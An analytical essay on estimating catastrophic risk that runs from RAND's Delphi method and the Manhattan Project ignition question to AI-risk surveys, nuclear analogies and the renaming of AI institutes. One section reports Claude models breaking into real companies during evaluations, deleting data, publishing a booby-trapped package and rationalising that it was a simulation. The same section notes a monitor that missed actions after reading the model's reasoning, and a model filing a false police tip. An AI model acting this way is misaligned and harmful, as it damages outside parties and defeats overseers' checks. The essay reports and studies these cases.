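Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, also at RAND, devised the **Delphi method** to combine experts' guesses without letting the most senior or talkative person sway the others. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. Between rounds, the organisers passed on facts and reasons without saying who had supplied them. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 by the end.

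Experts can agree and still be wrong, and only a war could have tested these estimates. A later panel made a forecast that could be checked. In a 1964 RAND Delphi study, the median forecast was that by 1990 a machine would understand standard intelligence tests and score above 150, but no machine came close by then. Harold Sackman, writing for RAND in 1974, rejected the method as unscientific, partly because anonymous experts are not accountable for what they say.

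### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND in 1959, and in 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He doubted that a probability can express every kind of uncertainty, and he argued against the statistician Leonard Savage's theory that a rational person acts as if she had assigned a probability to every event. *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015) reports that he first presented his argument to other decision theorists at Harvard and RAND in the late 1950s.

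Imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and each bet pays as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| III | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| IV | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet I to bet II, because they know that 30 balls are red, while there may be no black ones. Most also prefer IV to III, because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. But no set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black. Bets III and IV both pay on yellow, so preferring IV to III implies that black is more likely than red.

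Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty **ambiguity**. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that many reasonable people deliberately choose this way, acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. They can average the payoff they expect with the lowest payoff they consider possible, giving the expected payoff more weight the more they trust their information. Suppose someone's best guess is 30 black balls, and she weights the two figures equally. Bet I is worth $33 to her because it involves no ambiguity. Bet II is worth only $17, halfway between $33 and nothing. By the same rule, III is worth $50 and IV is worth $67, so she makes the usual choices.

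Followers of Savage reply that this caution can cost money. Bets II and III together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do bets I and IV. Someone who pays a dollar to swap II for I, and another to swap III for IV, has therefore spent two dollars for nothing. This is a good reason to consider related bets together, but a government usually faces one unfamiliar danger at a time, with no second bet to offset the first.

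For a catastrophe, the rule can make a large difference. Suppose an official's best estimate of the risk is 5 per cent, her worst credible estimate is 50 per cent, and she gives the best estimate four-fifths of the weight. She would then act as if the risk were 14 per cent. If somebody persuaded her that the worst credible estimate was 90 per cent, she would act as if the risk were 22 per cent, although her best estimate had not changed.

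### Three in a million

Before RAND existed, physicists had considered whether an atomic bomb could end the world. In 1942 Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether a bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely.

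Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the argument that Teller and two colleagues wrote up in 1946. Fusion adds energy to hot air, while radiation carries energy away. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, so the physicists calculated a "safety factor", the loss divided by the gain. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a high rate. The factor still stayed above 1, so by their calculation the reaction would die out. Measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that the true rate was lower than they had assumed.

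The calculation produced a ratio, so the famous probability of three in a million must have come from elsewhere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck recounted a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton said he would not go ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth was more than about three in a million, and "calculation proved the figures slightly less". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also describes three in a million as the limit for going ahead.

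Later writers changed both the number and its meaning. In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley cited it as the estimated probability of disaster. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* changed it to one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure, and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats that version. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times Buck's figure, though it calls the story apocryphal.

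Bethe rejected them all. He replied to Dudley that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations. Wiescher and Langanke think that nobody could have ruled out ignition before the first test, in July 1945, because the fusion rates were unmeasured. Bethe was right that the air would not ignite, and an argument that assumes the worst possible rate does not depend on knowing the true one. But the people relying on the argument also had to consider whether it contained a mistake. The 1946 report recommended further work because the reasoning was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

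Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg expressed this concern as a formula in 2010:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose an argument implies that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such arguments is flawed, and the risk when the argument is flawed is 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is flawed. Bomb designers have made serious mistakes. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an essay on the American hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954, reports that the designers expected a yield of four to six megatons and got about fourteen. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield.

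Compton's limit also shows how a catastrophe differs from the hazards Chauncey Starr studied. The limit, a chance of three in a million, was about 33 times stricter than the upper bound Starr proposed for a person's yearly risk from a nuclear plant. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, in return for a weapon Compton hoped would help win a war. But a catastrophe would have killed everyone at once, leaving nobody to recover or learn from the mistake. Compton apparently thought this mattered more than the expected number of deaths, since he told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

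### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Max Tegmark of MIT and three of his students, proposes that researchers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control. The paper's main experiments are games in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. With a gap of 400 points between them on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, the supervisor succeeded in an estimated 9.4 per cent of war games and 51.7 per cent of debates. A judge tossing a coin would be right in 50 per cent of debates.

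*Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a Guardian report that Tegmark had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That figure is close to the failure rate in the war games, but nobody knows how well the games represent a real escape attempt. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* describes them as fairly simple and calls for tests in more realistic settings.

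The paper also shows how risk accumulates. If developers hand over to a new AI at regular intervals, and each handover fails with probability *p*, the chance of keeping control through *n* handovers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below one half after seven handovers if *p* is 10 per cent, and after 69 if *p* is 1 per cent. The formula holds only if *p* stays constant, but *p* might fall as developers learn from each handover, or rise if each new AI is harder to supervise.

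Teller's group could put an upper limit on the fusion rate because it knew the size of a nitrogen nucleus. No comparable limit exists for what a superintelligent AI might do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and argues that research on controlling AI cannot yet use such a target. The field has no record of past failures to count and no settled list of the ways a system can fail, and the systems keep changing. Navaie would instead require stronger evidence for a safety claim as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. A developer can follow that rule without knowing the Compton constant, but someone still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.

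### From nuclear war to existential risk

Writers on nuclear war were the first to argue at length that human extinction is a special kind of loss. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the largest difference lay between the two wars, because only the second would prevent all the generations to come, whereas most people would see it between peace and the first war. The astronomer Carl Sagan had estimated in 1983 that those generations would contain about 500 trillion people, assuming that humanity lasted another ten million years. If those people count fully, Compton's limit of three in a million amounts to an expected loss of 1.5 billion lives rather than 7,000. Many philosophers deny that people who never come to exist have lost anything, and Sagan's figure also depends on a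 guess about the far future.

The worry about intelligent machines has a separate origin. In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

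In a 2002 paper, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom listed both nuclear war and a badly programmed superintelligence as **existential risks**, meaning risks that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. He called the first atomic explosion the first man-made existential risk because Manhattan Project scientists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, though this later proved impossible. He also thought it would be a mistake to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he based this on his own judgement, not a model.

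*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reports that participants in conference sessions in 2009 and 2010 discussed using probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear safety method used in the *Reactor Safety Study*, to examine claims about superintelligence. They also compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War.

### The community and its forecasts

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies the community that carried these ideas into AI research. It traces the community to overlapping groups interested in existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It examines four practices that sustain the community: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read about existential risk on a forum, get advice on a career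 in AI safety and later write papers that the same forum discusses. The paper argues that these practices reinforce one another, and that outsiders need to understand them to judge the community's claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

The origin of a belief does not make it false. But if 20 people agree that the danger is high, their agreement is weaker evidence when they share a reading list than when they reached the conclusion separately. Delphi's organisers hid participants' names to make their judgements more independent, whereas on a forum everyone can see what the most respected members think.

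Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus offer a partial remedy by scoring people on their record. Users give probabilities for future events, and the platform combines them and later checks them against what happened. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so low scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 10 per cent scores 0.01, while one who gave it 1 per cent scores 0.0001. The method fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasters who had predicted it. People could see scores only if extinction had not happened, and those scores would favour forecasters who had said zero. A good record on elections or chip sales is some evidence of sound judgement, but that judgement may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

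### What the surveys found

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had run a months-long tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, exchanged arguments and revised their answers.

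| Respondents | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

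A minority of very high answers raised the means in the 2023 survey to 14 to 19 per cent. In the third row, losing control received a higher median than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of those ways and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, and the wording probably brought a particular danger to mind. Since a change of wording can double the median, the result is better evidence of how worried researchers are than of how large the danger is.

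Unlike Dalkey and Helmer's seven experts, the tournament's participants barely moved towards agreement, even though they had months to persuade one another. Both exercises also predate the far more capable models of 2026. Individuals can also change their minds quickly. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks put the chance of doom at 20 per cent in 2021 and 80 per cent in 2023, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

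As with Buck's figure, people can repeat a number without the caveat that came with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to slow AI down. It assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and about 40 per cent if outside assessors had to judge each company's safety case and the government capped the risk. Both figures come from a worked example by another group, and the paper states that its numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate the risk. It also runs the model with 25 per cent. A headline that safety cases would nearly halve the danger would present an assumption as a result.

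### Arms races and deterrence

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She reports that scholars mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because companies also build AI to write software or diagnose illness, but that they do see a possible arms race in military uses. One model of technology races suggests that better safety research can raise the danger if it encourages a developer to release a less mature system sooner.

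The Manhattan Project shows the danger of racing a rival whose progress is hard to see. Fear of a German bomb drove the work, but according to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up on building one by 1942. Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until intelligence in 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers between 10 and 25. The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* introduces Ahmed's argument that AI safety is sustained by constantly renewed urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. China does have capable AI developers, so the comparison with Germany is imperfect, but a government can still overestimate how close a real rival is.

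Secrecy may not provide much of a lead either. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. Toby Ord, one of the scholars Hatz reviews, concludes that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate, so a leading developer should not plan to leave safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system.

The most direct strategic borrowing is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They adapted it from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would start a nuclear war if the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligent AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres. They thought the major powers were already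 in roughly this position.

The two threats differ in how much they would harm a state that ignores them. Suppose victory is worth 100 to a state, and its rival has a probability *q* of detecting and stopping the attempt, which would inflict a loss of *C* on the state. The attempt is worth making only if (1 − *q*) × 100 is greater than *q* × *C*. If *C* is 10,000, as in a nuclear war, even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter. If *C* is 50, for the loss of some data centres, the chance has to exceed two-thirds to deter. MAIM therefore requires much better intelligence about the rival than mutual destruction did.

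Large data centres are easy to see from space, but satellite images don't show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or serving a chatbot. A nuclear power could wait until it was attacked and then retaliate, but a state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, and may bomb a harmless project by mistake. In this respect MAIM is more like Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor than like mutual assured destruction.

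### Inspection

In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw this proposal, the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve the American lead and rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed only in 1968, after both superpowers had become able to destroy each other. Some scholars in Hatz's review infer that an AI treaty would also fail if it locked in one country's advantage, and that agreement may have to wait until the major powers see restraint as in their own interest.

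The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares its material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so they know what size of discrepancy to look for. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites.

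Advanced computer chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre. But chips give off no radiation that would reveal a hidden store, and the same chip can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous model. A model's weights are even harder to track, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, whereas 8 kilograms of stolen plutonium would be missing from the inventory. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Mauricio Baker argued that the problem might still be manageable if governments concentrated on chips and developed verification methods early.

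Hatz defends the nuclear comparison even where policies do not transfer, because it gives scholars a vocabulary for strategy, provides examples of past failures and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it sets a low standard, since even a policy that would fail for AI counts as a useful lesson. Her review included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it cannot show whether aviation or banking would have provided better ones.

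### Limits on computing power

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Officials needed a test for any machine and relied heavily on speed, later measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. They had to keep raising the limit as ordinary computers improved. In 1999, five years after CoCom closed, Apple boasted in an advertisement that its Power Mac G4 was fast enough to fall under American export limits.

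In October 2022, the United States revived this approach with rules on selling AI chips to China. The link to the older controls is documented, since the Commerce Department had long administered those and also issued the new rules. The new rules restricted chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections, and a year later the department rewrote the test for which chips were covered.

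Thresholds for AI training count the total operations used to build a model, rather than operations per second. President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk". Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ in about 290 days, and 100,000 of them would take 29. Regulators can limit speed to control who can buy the equipment, but a threshold on total operations identifies which models deserve attention, however long they took to train.

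A developer can calculate the total before training starts, which makes it a convenient trigger for tests or reports, but it is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on virus genomes may be more dangerous than a large one trained on weather data, which is why the 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. CoCom's limits became outdated because harmless machines came to exceed them. AI thresholds can fail in that way too, but they can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below both general thresholds.

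## Safety and security as competing names

Regulators set computing thresholds to identify dangerous models before the public can use them. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' computers during tests meant to measure such dangers. Within six weeks, it changed what it called these break-ins.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer in a made-up scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Irregular, the outside evaluator, had built the test environment. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents:

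| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
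| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

### Accident, breach or misalignment

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 30 July 2026, covered the first three. It classed them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. On this view, the models acted on false instructions, arguably reasonably. The remedies were to check the connection before each test, tell the model which systems were off limits and watch the tests live. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security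 company Sophos recalled describing an earlier escape by OpenAI's models as a containment story more than an attacker story, and found the same lessons in Anthropic's report.

For the three affected companies, the incident was a security breach regardless of what Claude had believed. Anyone who treats an incident as a breach has to tell the victims, and Anthropic began contacting the companies on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

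By September Anthropic had withdrawn its first judgement and called the behaviour misaligned. It conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Staff had since edited the evidence in Mythos 5's transcript and rerun the model from points partway through. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed separate copies of the model single results from the incident without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly.

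This diagnosis led Anthropic to examine Mythos 5's training history, which inspecting the network would not have revealed. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward giving up when a task is impossible. It released the version without the exercises, which employees found much more usable, and now thinks that leaving them out was probably a mistake. Anthropic also found a weakness in one of its monitors, a model that checks transcripts afterwards for dangerous actions. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read Mythos 5's reasoning, but about 1 per cent when it could, because the reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real.

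Measurements of the model's internal activity only weakly suggested that its statements differed from its internal state, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. But the misconfiguration cannot fully explain the model's unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took such actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had connected it to the internet on purpose.

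A developer can use both remedies. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. At those rates, if a developer left ten tests a year connected to the internet by mistake, Mythos 5 would do serious harm in eight of them and a newer model in three. If better checks cut the mistakes from ten to one, the newer model's figure would fall to 0.3. The rates in ordinary tests are probably lower, because the simulated exercise had no legitimate solution. Sealing the test environment does not protect outsiders once a customer connects the model to the internet. They then depend on the model's behaviour and the filters around it.

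In October Anthropic disclosed milder incidents on government websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that staff had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called such behaviour unintended. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the White House's new AI task force called it unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, and the administration told AI companies to notify victims and fix the problems. "Fraudulent" normally implies an intention to deceive, which nobody has shown in this case. The duty to notify makes sense even without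 that intention, because a police force needs to know if there is a false tip in its files.

### Two accounts of where AI safety began

Anthropic is uncertain about labels, and accounts of the field's origins also differ. In one account, AI safety began with worries about superintelligence, from I. J. Good to Nick Bostrom and the online forums of the 2000s. In the other, it extends the work of engineers who made aircraft, medicines and computers safer.

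In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) support the engineering account with a literature review. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers, kept 383, and sorted those into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as blurred images that a program misclassifies. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included work on agents that might resist correction or rewrite their own code. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practice, and that presenting it as a project about existential risk drives away researchers who do not share that concern.

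The review's method made this result more likely. A search for "robust" finds many papers on recognising blurred images. The review excluded most papers without peer review, as well as forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits, and that their search ended in November 2023. They also excluded papers about a single narrow use, which probably removed some of the work closest to traditional safety engineering, since engineers usually certify a system for a particular use.

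Their evidence refutes the claim that AI safety research is only about existential risk, but it is weaker on where the field came from. They argue, for example, that research on attacks against neural networks mirrors the protection of computer networks, but this similarity doesn't show that one grew out of the other. Showing that would require knowing how many of the 383 papers cite safety engineers. Both accounts of the field's origins can be right, because the community that calls itself "AI safety" has documented roots in the existential-risk movement, while many of its technical methods come from machine learning and control engineering.

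### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York start from the engineering meaning of "safety" and ask how far the word has moved from it. They borrow the idea of **concept creep** from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of words about harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. The word later widened to include milder cases, such as unrepeated or unintentional acts (vertical creep), and new kinds of case, such as the behaviour of adults at work (horizontal creep).

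For engineers, harm to people traditionally meant death, injury or severe psychological damage. Fearnley and Habli give biased hiring software as an example of horizontal creep, because being denied a job through discrimination is a different kind of harm from physical injury. A social media feed that leaves its users anxious or isolated is an example of vertical creep, because the harm is still to health but is milder than the trauma engineers used to count.

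They see benefits in the change. A developer who considers more kinds of harm may notice how they interact, and must specify which harms its safety case covers and for whom. The drawbacks include quarrels between researchers and a loss of meaning in the word "safety". They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and find jobs for laid-off workers.

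A wide definition of safety can also let an average hide a serious problem. Suppose a developer scores a model on refusing to write insults and on refusing to help with weapons. The first version scores 80 and 90 per cent, an average of 85. The next scores 98 and 80, an average of 89. The developer could announce a safer model, although it now helps with weapons twice as often. Reporting the two scores separately would reveal this, and nobody would have to decide whether insults are a safety matter.

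Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk as horizontal creep, but this is less convincing. A concept can creep only if the people using it start from the older meaning, and Good and Bostrom did not start from the engineers' definition. System safety also developed around nuclear missiles, so mass death was not new to it. Fearnley and Habli reply in part that existential risk includes the loss of human control over the future, which is not a physical injury. That makes it a new kind of harm for engineers, but it doesn't show that the engineers' use of the word changed.

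### When a problem becomes a security threat

The term "security" can widen too. In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, political scientists of the Copenhagen School, explained what happens when it does through their theory of **securitisation**. The process begins when someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, the government can justify exceptional measures, such as secrecy or suspending ordinary rules. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only a "securitising move". The theory describes what people allow once they accept the label, whether or not the threat is real.

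In 2005, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum distinguished technical computer security, which protects machines and their users from attack, from "cybersecurity", in which governments treat networks as a matter of national survival. If a worm infects a hospital's computers, the hospital may treat it as a technical problem and repair its own machines, while a government that regards the worm as an attack on the nation may want to monitor everyone's traffic. Nissenbaum warned that people could move from the technical meaning to the national one without noticing that the justification had changed.

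In 2009 Lene Hansen and Nissenbaum identified three habits of argument typical of cybersecurity. Speakers describe a chain of disasters that has never happened, in which a network failure brings down banks, power and transport together. They connect it to everyday experience, such as a virus on a home computer. They also leave the question to technical experts, whose judgement then seems politically neutral. All three habits occur in debates about AI, and the 2026 incidents illustrate the reliance on experts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Outsiders could not repeat this search, though Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

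### The institutes change their names

Britain announced on 14 February 2025 that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Ian Hogarth, who stayed on as chair, said the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

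The institute's earlier publications do not entirely support him. Fearnley and Habli quote a description of its remit that included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and AI's influence on democracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had asked the government in 2023 for a broad definition of this kind, and one of its directors objected in 2025 that the government had cut bias out. That criticism is right about the mandate, but the government's institute went on testing models and developing safety cases. In July 2025 it also launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, a subject with little connection to ordinary crime.

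The American institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His complaint is close to the Copenhagen School's suspicion, but the center's new duties were largely about national security. It was to test models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

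The mandate had begun to change before the renaming. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside researchers working with the institute, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". One researcher feared that discriminatory software would now go unchecked. As in Britain, fairness was dropped from the mandate while tests for weapons and hacking remained.

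Under securitisation theory, we would expect exceptional measures to follow these changes, but few have. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which presented advanced AI as a source of new national security concerns. Newsday reports that the order let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agreed. So far this looks more like a securitising move than securitisation, because a government that had fully accepted the threat would be unlikely to leave that choice to the developer.

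By October 2026 the American center had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but control over it may change more than its name did. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from that month that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. One White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. If the move goes ahead, people who test models will work much closer to the politicians who decide what to do about the results.

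### "Super Intelligence"

That name followed the White House's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints the text. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not laws, but need not change existing contracts or regulations. The stated reason is that current systems do far more than imitate human intelligence. Trump said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

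Critics regard the change as marketing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* objects that the new term does not resolve worries about electricity bills and runaway systems, and adds that it is likely to cause confusion because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a machine that surpasses people at every mental task. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

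Supporters of the term "super intelligence" do not all mean the same thing by it. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed his programme to match. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts, and contrasts them with chess engines and spam filters. But the executive order gives "SI" the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, that definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so in federal documents the term now includes spam filters.

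The mismatch could cause practical trouble. Two members of Congress have proposed banning the development of superintelligence, with penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. If such a ban used the order's definition, it would cover spam filters. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, which could fix the problem or write it into law. Until then, Mondaq warns, federal usage may diverge from the state laws, industry standards and company rules that still refer to AI.

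The order has mostly changed the vocabulary agencies use in their daily work. The day after the order, NIST updated its web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts" as research, testing, guidelines and standards. The order is not an example of securitisation, because it presents the technology as an opportunity and names no threat.

A better candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that objected to Claude's police tip. Trump announced it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests a security problem, but Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the heads of the consumer protection and federal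 personnel agencies among its other leaders, and Trump described its task as keeping America ahead. He has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", which makes it harder to persuade an audience that its survival is at stake.

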